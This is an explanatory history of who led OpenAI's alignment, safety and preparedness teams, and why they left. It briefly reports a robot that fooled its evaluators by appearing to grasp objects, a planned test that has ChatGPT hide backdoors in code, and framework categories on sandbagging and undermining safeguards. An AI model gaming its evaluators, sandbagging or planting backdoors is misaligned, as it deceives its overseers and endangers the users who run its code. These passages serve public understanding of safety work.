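# Who has led alignment and safety work at OpenAI, 2017–2026

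## What alignment and safety jobs has OpenAI had, and who held them before mid-2023?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Since 2017 it has assigned the safety of its AI systems to a series of teams, and most of their leaders have left or moved to other jobs.

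"Safety lead" can mean at least four different jobs at OpenAI. The first is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. A simple example is teaching a language model to answer a question when its original training only taught it to continue the text of a web page. The second job is more immediate: making products safe to release, which includes stopping a fraudster from using ChatGPT to write a thousand scam letters. The part of this work that deals with misuse of released products is called trust and safety. The third is testing for catastrophic abilities, such as whether a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The fourth is advising on policy and readiness, such as telling the leadership whether the company and the outside world are prepared for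 a system the company plans to build.

Some years later Zico Kolter, who chairs the board-level Safety and Security Committee, described a similar division of safety work. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he listed separate teams for guardrails and evaluations, catastrophic risk, alignment, and the written rules on model behavior, as well as investigators. Someone in one of these jobs may have no say over the others, so titles from the early years are easy to misread.

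### Paul Christiano and learning from comparisons

Paul Christiano came to OpenAI in 2017 after a doctorate in learning theory. The company then spoke simply of its "safety team", and Christiano, Dario Amodei and Alex Ray described an example of the team's work in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer normally writes the rule that hands out the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that rule well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the program learn the rule from people's choices instead:

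1. The program, or agent, acts in a simulated world, at first at random, and the software cuts clips of one to two seconds from what it does.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to score each moment so that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
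4. The agent trains to maximize the predicted reward. The software then picks new pairs of clips, favoring those on which several versions of the reward model disagree, and the cycle repeats.

The third step rests on one formula. The reward model treats the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

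where σ¹ and σ² are the clips, *o* and *a* are what the agent observes and does at each moment *t*, and r̂ is the estimated reward. Two clips with equal totals give a chance of 50%; a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts r̂ until these chances fit the choices that people actually made. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts who will win.

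A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. On a set of standard robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent, and the agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert.

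The method is also limited by what human evaluators can perceive. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Such a fix requires someone to notice the problem, and the harder part of alignment concerns systems whose misbehavior people might not notice.

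The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Christiano and his colleagues soon applied it to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried it on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues a passage of text. After 5,000 comparisons, the model could write in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. A penalty kept the trained model close to the original, because optimizing for the learned reward without restraint leads to incoherent text. The method worked less well for summarizing. Even after 60,000 comparisons, the models were "smart copiers" that took whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the copies, possibly because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy.

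Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their labelers and used larger models. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitating examples. The project belonged to OpenAI's Reflection team, which Christiano led.

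The Reflection team had seven people when Christiano advertised for more in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. (GPT-3 came out in May 2020.) He put 20% of the team's effort into applying basic alignment methods to the version of GPT-3 that customers used. Another 60% went into tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarizing more text than a labeler has time to read. For these tasks, the plan was to have weaker models, each working on a short stretch of text, help people oversee a stronger one. The remaining 20% went to conceptual work on problems that nobody knew how to oversee.

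Later biographies simplify who led alignment in those years. The OpenAI Foundation, which made Christiano a director in 2026, credits him with leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. But Geoffrey Irving lists leading the Reflection team among his past jobs in *Why I joined AISI*, and Christiano has said that he began managing the alignment team when Irving left. Irving was still publishing from OpenAI in September 2019 and Christiano was team lead by September 2020, so the handover probably happened between those dates. Daniel Filan was more careful when he introduced Christiano on the podcast AXRP in 2021, saying that he had worked on alignment at OpenAI, "eventually running their language model alignment team".

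Christiano left at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he was at first the only staff member. That spring, in *AMA*, an online question session, a reader asked why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. Christiano said his main reason was a "desire to work on more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment", and that he would probably have left sooner if Irving had not left. He said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", since many of the colleagues he talked with had gone and he had less to gain by staying. It also felt like a good time to change his team's management, though he said this "might have been a rationalization". He still thought OpenAI was a good place for people who wanted to do applied alignment work.

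### Dario Amodei and the founding of Anthropic

The best-known group to leave that winter went with Dario Amodei and founded Anthropic. Amodei was vice president of research when he left, though later accounts sometimes describe him as having run safety at OpenAI. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on December 29 and credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research jointly with Ilya Sutskever.

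Amodei certainly worked on safety. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences and both language-model papers that followed, and he was one of the three people who wrote the 2017 post recruiting for the safety team. This is consistent with an early leading role in safety but doesn't establish one. By 2020 his job covered all of OpenAI's research, including the models that made the company well known.

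In his parting words to coworkers, Amodei said he was proud of the work and that "we share the same goal" of safe AGI. OpenAI said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In the same announcement, the company expanded Mira Murati's job, making her senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Chief executive Sam Altman called safety "a key part of Mira's new role", so formal responsibility for it went to an executive who was also in charge of products.

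Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, tried to work out who else was leaving. Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced their own departures. Commenters also listed Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, relying partly on second-hand reports.

The split affected OpenAI's safety groups differently, according to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote in August 2022. Olah had led the work on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, and most of that work stopped after the split. Several of his former team stayed at OpenAI, but most of those moved to other subjects. The Reflection team lost nobody to Anthropic. Four of its seven members were still at OpenAI in 2022, and Christiano was one of the three who had left.

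Altman and Murati read a draft of Hilton's post, in which Hilton warned that the count of seven gave an incomplete picture of the split. Hilton later regretted raising the subject without being able to do it justice. In March 2026 Hilton added that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI, and accused the company's leadership of tending to make misleading statements. The narrow point about Reflection still looks sound, because the seven members can be checked against the summarization paper. But little can be inferred from it about the loss of senior people such as Amodei and Olah, who had influence in the company beyond any one team.

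### Jan Leike and InstructGPT

Jan Leike almost immediately took over Reflection, which was soon renamed the Alignment team. He had worked on the 2017 paper as a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and joined OpenAI around the start of 2021 to lead alignment. By that spring, Christiano was describing his old team as continuing "under Jan Leike". Leike shared the leadership with Ryan Lowe for a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the team's main paper of the period, lists both as team leads.

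That paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which guided a final round of reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so they reflected tasks that people wanted done.

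In a result from March 2022, months before ChatGPT, the labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Both models are long out of date, but at the time this was strong evidence that alignment work could make a commercial product more useful, a good argument for doing such work at a company that sells one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes and that they had fitted it to the preferences of their own labelers and researchers rather than to "human values" in any broad sense.

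In August 2022, Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and 100 people working on capabilities, or making the models more powerful. Some of the alignment researchers worked on models OpenAI was already selling, and others worked on methods for models too advanced for people to supervise. About 15 people worked on policy research, including a Governance team that advised the leadership on avoiding existential risk. Leike later co-led Superalignment, the team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to align systems much smarter than humans, and resigned in May 2024.

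### Dave Willner and trust and safety

Dave Willner, rather than any of these researchers, had the job of keeping abusive material out of the products. He had been on Facebook's original team of moderators and had written its first systematic content policies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. After working at Airbnb, he consulted for OpenAI, then became its first head of trust and safety. NDTV dates the appointment to February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT.

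Willner announced in July 2023 that he was stepping down. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI at the time, but the reasons Willner gave were the job's demands on his family and his wish to help smaller companies and people early in their careers. He wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted in the article that OpenAI was in "a high-intensity phase in its development — and so are our kids". Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reported that Murati, by then chief technology officer, would manage the team temporarily and Willner would advise until the end of the year. He later co-founded a company called Zentropi.

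### Three teams by December 2023

OpenAI never filled Willner's post. By December it had given up the search and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relayed a report by The Information. But Superalignment had existed since July and OpenAI had announced Preparedness in October, and neither team's job was ordinary content moderation. Only the third team, Safety Systems, had a remit close to Willner's.

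- **Safety Systems** worked on the safe release of current models and on preventing their misuse.
- **Superalignment** worked on how to align future systems more intelligent than people.
- **Preparedness** tested models for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm.

Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, described the teams more bluntly in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. He said Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products and Superalignment with bad AIs harming people, which left his own team with "bad people doing bad things with AI". Safety Systems and Preparedness sound nearly alike in that description, but they differed mostly in time and scale. Safety Systems had to protect the products people were already using, while Preparedness had to work out how the harm bad actors could do would change as models improved, and how to contain it. OpenAI (2023)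 published the first version of its rules for Preparedness's work, the Preparedness Framework, on December 18.

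## What was the Superalignment team, and why did its leaders leave?

The Superalignment team was OpenAI's effort to make superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who already ran the alignment team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), they set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. They thought superintelligence could arrive that decade and could lead to human extinction.

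They argued that RLHF would not be enough because people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. So the team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to apply it to the rest of the problem. Even that first system would be hard to get right, so the team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too difficult to check unaided. It would also automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside a model. Finally, the team planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them.

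Sutskever and Leike admitted that they might fail, and said that a solution had to come with enough evidence to convince other machine-learning researchers. In an AXRP interview from the same month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

The team's best-known experiment appeared in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. They had no superhuman model to test, so they put a small AI model in the place of the human and a large one in the place of the superhuman AI:

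1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained the large model, the "student", on those flawed labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this score the ceiling.

A student that merely copied its teacher would do no better than the teacher. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training, and the hope was that flawed labels would be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

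$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

That is roughly what happened on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. The researchers raised the share to nearly 80% by changing the training to encourage confident predictions, which put the student close to GPT-3.5. Results were much worse when they trained a reward model for RLHF. No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

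The analogy was also imperfect. GPT-4 was trained on text written by people, which already included examples of human-level performance; superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A future model might also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a smaller model's. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traced the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective, and warned that a student trained too long overfits to the teacher's labels. The 2023 scores came from models that are now long out of date, but researchers were still building on the experimental design two years later.

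### Did OpenAI deliver the computing power?

OpenAI had promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialized chips. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the Superalignment team never got close to that amount. Six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's quarterly budgets gave it far less, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

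According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share of OpenAI's computing power was around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Giving a team 1–2% of OpenAI's compute could be consistent with the 20% pledge, because the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If it had secured 100 units by then, the pledge was for 20 units over four years. If its total grew to 1,000 units by mid-2027, those 20 units would be 2% of it.

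The New Yorker's figure is more damaging if it refers to the original 100 units. On that reading, the team got one or two units in the roughly ten months it existed, when an even schedule would have given it just over four. OpenAI could still say that it planned to provide most of the compute later. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and that it could have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

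Another loophole in the announcement was that work elsewhere in the company could count toward the compute pledge. OpenAI promised the compute to "the problem of superintelligence alignment", and though it called the new team its "chief basic research bet", it said that many teams would contribute.

So neither report can prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, which had three years left to run when the team closed. But Kahn's account is good evidence that the people doing the work were short of compute and that executives knew it. Leike had said much the same under his own name four days before Kahn's article. Only OpenAI's figures for the compute it had secured by July 2023, and for how much it later used on this problem, could show whether it broke the pledge.

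In the summer of 2024, Altman said OpenAI was still committed to keeping 20% of its computing resources for safety initiatives, according to NBC DFW. Safety is a much broader category than superintelligence alignment, so OpenAI could meet this version of the commitment by spending the compute on guardrails for ChatGPT.

### From the board crisis to the end of the team

Sutskever's role in leading Superalignment ended less than five months after it began. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire Altman and told him the decision. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing, and Altman returned. Sutskever then left the board. It is unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the firing. Helen Toner, who also lost her board seat, later said that Altman had given the board wrong information about the company's safety processes. An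 outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, however, found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety.

Sutskever remained an employee, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work and played no role in directing the team, contradicting reports that he was leading it remotely. Without him, they said, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five sources said that access to compute worsened after the boardroom crisis, but another disagreed, saying the team had struggled to get it from the start.

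On May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" and, as Hetzner (2024) noted, endorsed Altman, Murati, president Greg Brockman and his own successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He cited no complaint, saying only that he was going to work on a project that meant a lot to him. Press reports, however, attributed his exit to disagreements with Altman over the pace of development.

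Leike resigned within hours, at first without explanation. Three days later he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. His complaint went beyond superintelligence, as he also wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparedness for its next generations of models.

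That same day OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the team. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024), the company described the change as integrating the group more deeply across its research. OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on May 18, thanking him and defending OpenAI's record, including its work to release GPT-4 safely. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted them as saying that they did not yet know when future models would reach their safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Kahn read the post as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models in development. That seems a little too strong, since Altman and Brockman also promised safety research "targeting different timescales". But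 they did not mention the 20% pledge or answer the complaint about compute.

### John Schulman's short tenure

OpenAI gave the alignment work to John Schulman, another cofounder, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. He had co-led post-training, the stage where OpenAI refines its models for ChatGPT. As head of alignment science, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI formed that spring.

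On August 5, 2024, after less than three months in the role, Schulman announced that he was leaving for Anthropic because he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research, saying that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area". He added, as quoted in ARY News' *OpenAI co-founder quits, joins rival company*, that at Anthropic he could work alongside people "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". An OpenAI spokesperson thanked him for his "dedicated efforts in advancing alignment research".

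Schulman's account is hard to reconcile with Leike's. They may have been describing different periods, and OpenAI had good reason to treat its new head of alignment well after the embarrassment of May. Schulman had also spent years on the product side of research, where compute was presumably easier to get. Still, his statement is the clearest in OpenAI's favor by anyone who held the job, and he made it while leaving for a competitor.

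By February 2025 all three men were at rival companies. Leike was at Anthropic, and Sutskever had co-founded the startup Safe Superintelligence. Schulman had moved again, from Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

### What could departing staff say?

The week Leike resigned, Vox's Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade signers from ever criticizing the company. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it", she wrote, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Departing employees who did not sign within 60 days stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than their salary.

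Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision one of the few things that had "genuinely embarrassed" him in running the company, and said he had not known about it. Days later Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim of ignorance. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity threat. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but it makes not knowing about it harder to excuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher by then at Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a 2025 declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov said Altman had lied to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices and his involvement in them.

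OpenAI reversed the policy on May 23, 2024. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and it removed the terms from its exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also reported that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon apologized. OpenAI released former employees from their nondisparagement clauses unless "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such a deal, but whether Sutskever or Leike had one is not public.

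These terms make silence before late May 2024 nearly useless as evidence. Someone who left quietly may have been content or may have been protecting a large sum of money. Sutskever's friendly statement deserves some of the same doubt, particularly because Tech Brew reports that one of his internal memos listed "Lying" first in a "consistent pattern" of behavior by Altman. But he had publicly regretted the firing and may have meant what he wrote. Leike's criticism counts for more because it came before the reversal, when speaking out could still have cost him a lot of money. Schulman's praise is easier to trust than Sutskever's because he left after OpenAI had dropped the terms, though he may have wanted to stay friendly with a company in which he probably still held a stake.

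### Were the resignations a warning?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He thought many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it, but said he could not speak for all of them.

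Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left OpenAI, and his count depends on who qualifies as an AGI safety researcher. He acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment were doing similar work on other teams. The weak-to-strong paper had twelve authors, and at least seven had left OpenAI by the time he spoke. This makes a loss of about half believable for the group closest to Superalignment, though it doesn't confirm his figure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", but did not give a count.

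Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, found the departures alarming in themselves. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), he wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk to work, because it had the leading models to study, plenty of money and talent, and a close view of anything dangerous that emerged. He reasoned that people who believed in the risk would give that up only if OpenAI had clearly stopped supporting their work.

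Salib rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were exaggerating the danger to stay relevant, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. Even if opinion inside OpenAI had sincerely changed, he argued, the company was reckless to close the team ten months after describing the problem as a threat to humanity, while its own experts remained worried.

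Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a much less flattering explanation in remarks quoted by The Decoder. He said that people who gather around a belief in "an impending Great Evil" grow more extreme until their organization sidelines them and they leave. On this view, OpenAI's managers had realized that AGI was further off than the safety team feared, and cut the team's resources accordingly. But The Decoder pointed out that Schulman, whom those managers chose to take over, also thought AGI was possible soon.

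A better reply is that Salib overstated what the people who left gave up. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which had advanced models and an interest in the same research. They could have moved simply because they believed the work would go better there. Sutskever's departure is even weaker evidence, because he had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, and few people could have stayed comfortably after that, whatever they thought about safety.

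OpenAI's leaders could also have taken the risk seriously but disagreed with the departing employees about how to reduce it. Axios described the leaders' strategy as releasing AI to many people quickly so that its flaws would show up early. It judged the departures at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" against that strategy as a sign of a wider split. A disagreement over strategy fits the public record better than either of Salib's two options, that the company had abandoned safety or that the employees were deluded. But it doesn't fully answer Leike, because much of what he wanted, such as better security and monitoring, is just as necessary for a company that learns by releasing products.

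## Who ran Preparedness, Safety Systems and AGI Readiness, and why did those posts change hands?

Unlike Jan Leike, who protested openly, most of the people who ran OpenAI's other safety teams left or took other jobs inside the company without publicly criticizing it. OpenAI did not announce some of these changes, which makes the reasons for them harder to establish.

### How the first Preparedness Framework worked

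OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and named Aleksander Mądry as its head. Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked full-time at OpenAI for about six months, according to DIGIT. His team had to test models for abilities that could cause catastrophes and write the rules for how OpenAI would respond to the results.

Those rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dealt with risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The team would score models in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research without human help. Each category had four levels, shown here for CBRN threats:

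| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives about as much help as a textbook or search engine | No special restriction |
| Medium | Gives experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat | No special restriction |
| High | Helps someone with basic training make a known threat, or lets an expert develop a new one | Tighten security against theft; hold back release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
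| Critical | Helps anyone make a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people | Stop making the model more capable until safeguards bring the risk down to high |

A high score in any category triggered the same restrictions. At the critical level, OpenAI also needed reliable evidence that the model would not start such dangerous tasks without being told to.

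The team would score each model with and without its safeguards. It would first test without them and try to find the worst the model could do, including by fine-tuning (further training) a version for the misuse being tested. If that version could guide a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen, the model would score high, and OpenAI would have to protect it against theft. The team would then repeat the tests with safeguards in place, such as training the model to refuse or limiting access to trusted users. If the model could now give meaningful help only to experts, its score would fall to medium and OpenAI could release it.

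The Framework included a sample scorecard, with invented scores, that listed possible tests. In one, biologists would write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others also using a GPT model. In another, the team would tell ChatGPT to hide backdoors in the code it wrote, then see whether any OpenAI employees ran it. OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations during training, including whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. It admitted the thresholds between levels were speculative.

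The head of Preparedness could not block a release. The team sent a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel whose members the leadership appointed. The group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate could decide without waiting for them, and only the board could overrule that decision. The head's formal power was therefore limited to designing the tests and reporting the results to the board, and any further influence was personal.

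### Aleksander Mądry's reassignment

Mądry held the post for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI told staff that he was moving to research on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem before answering. Stephanie Palazzolo broke the news in The Information article *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI called the new job a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who had seen the announcement told Palazzolo that it looked much less prominent than his old one.

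A former senior employee was more worried, and told the AI newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that Mądry had at one time been the only person in a safety job who was "empowered at all". This can't be literally about job titles, because when Mądry moved, John Schulman was still head of alignment science and Lilian Weng was running Safety Systems, and both sat with him on the Safety and Security Committee. The claim may be right about influence, which outsiders can't measure, but it comes from one anonymous person and doesn't explain why OpenAI moved him.

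OpenAI's explanation is plausible too. Reasoning was one of its main research priorities, and it released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. The two accounts could both be true, as Mądry may have gained a more important research job while safety lost an influential advocate. Obsolete noted that the move came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety concerns, but because the move came first, the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

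Mądry stayed almost two more years and left in May 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's July 2026 round-up of departed safety leaders. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report by The Verge, said he planned a new venture on the economic implications of AI. Neither account mentions a complaint about safety.

### Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and the 2025 Framework

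Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness in July 2024, while Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed its daily work. Quiñonero Candela gave up the post around late March 2025. About three weeks later, he announced on LinkedIn that he was now an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications of AI, and said he had last contributed code 11 years earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity" but was focusing on other work that excited him.

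His main contribution was to the second version of the Framework, which the spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing. OpenAI published it on April 15, 2025, shortly after Obsolete asked about his move. It had three "Tracked Categories", areas where test results could delay a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed biological and chemical capabilities first, and The Decoder gave the other two as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

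The updated framework no longer listed persuasion among its risks. In the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the 2023 rules, a model that could sway a country as effectively as a nationwide political campaigner would have scored high, and OpenAI could not have released it without effective safeguards. The new criteria may explain the omission, since damage to public debate is often gradual and hard to measure, but the worry is that a company might overlook such damage for the same reasons.

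OpenAI also created "Research Categories" for dangers that did not yet meet all the criteria. *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework* listed them as long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Naming sandbagging was an improvement, because a model that hides its abilities could defeat the whole testing system. But moving replication and nuclear threats to the research list loosened the rules, because in 2023 they had belonged to categories with binding thresholds.

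Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also changed the scoring, dropping the low and medium levels and keeping high and critical. Before releasing a model at either level, OpenAI now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The first version had required safeguards to bring a model's score down to a defined level, while "sufficiently" leaves more to judgment, though OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new requirement as stronger. The update also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

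Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was "overall happy" to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His example was its earlier promise to test models fine-tuned to perform better in dangerous fields, such as bioengineering. That promise mattered because someone who stole a model that seemed harmless in ordinary testing might be able to make it dangerous with a little extra training.

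### Who was responsible after Quiñonero Candela?

OpenAI did not immediately appoint another head of Preparedness. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, and that "all governance" had moved to the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for about two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions on which safeguards a model needed.

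Agarwal was therefore probably responsible for the work in the spring of 2025, although OpenAI's leaders had the final say. The chair rotated yearly, so her full term would have ended around February 2026, when Dylan Scandinaro became head of Preparedness. It is unclear whether Agarwal served the full term.

A rotating chair could bring in fresh views, as OpenAI said, and the system would depend less on one person's standing with Altman. But the 2025 Framework did not name the group's members, so outsiders could not tell who had judged a model safe. Another former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

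### Lilian Weng and Safety Systems

Weng led Safety Systems, which had the more immediate job of assessing models before release and reducing the risks it found. It also worked with Preparedness to monitor misuse of released models. Weng left in November 2024 as vice president of research and safety, after almost seven years at OpenAI.

In her leaving statement, Weng said OpenAI had set a new industry standard for training models that were both powerful and responsible, according to 金融界. WIRED reported that she left to cofound Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's startup, with other OpenAI researchers, and that Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. The chance to build a company with former colleagues is enough to explain her exit, though her praise doesn't rule out private disagreements.

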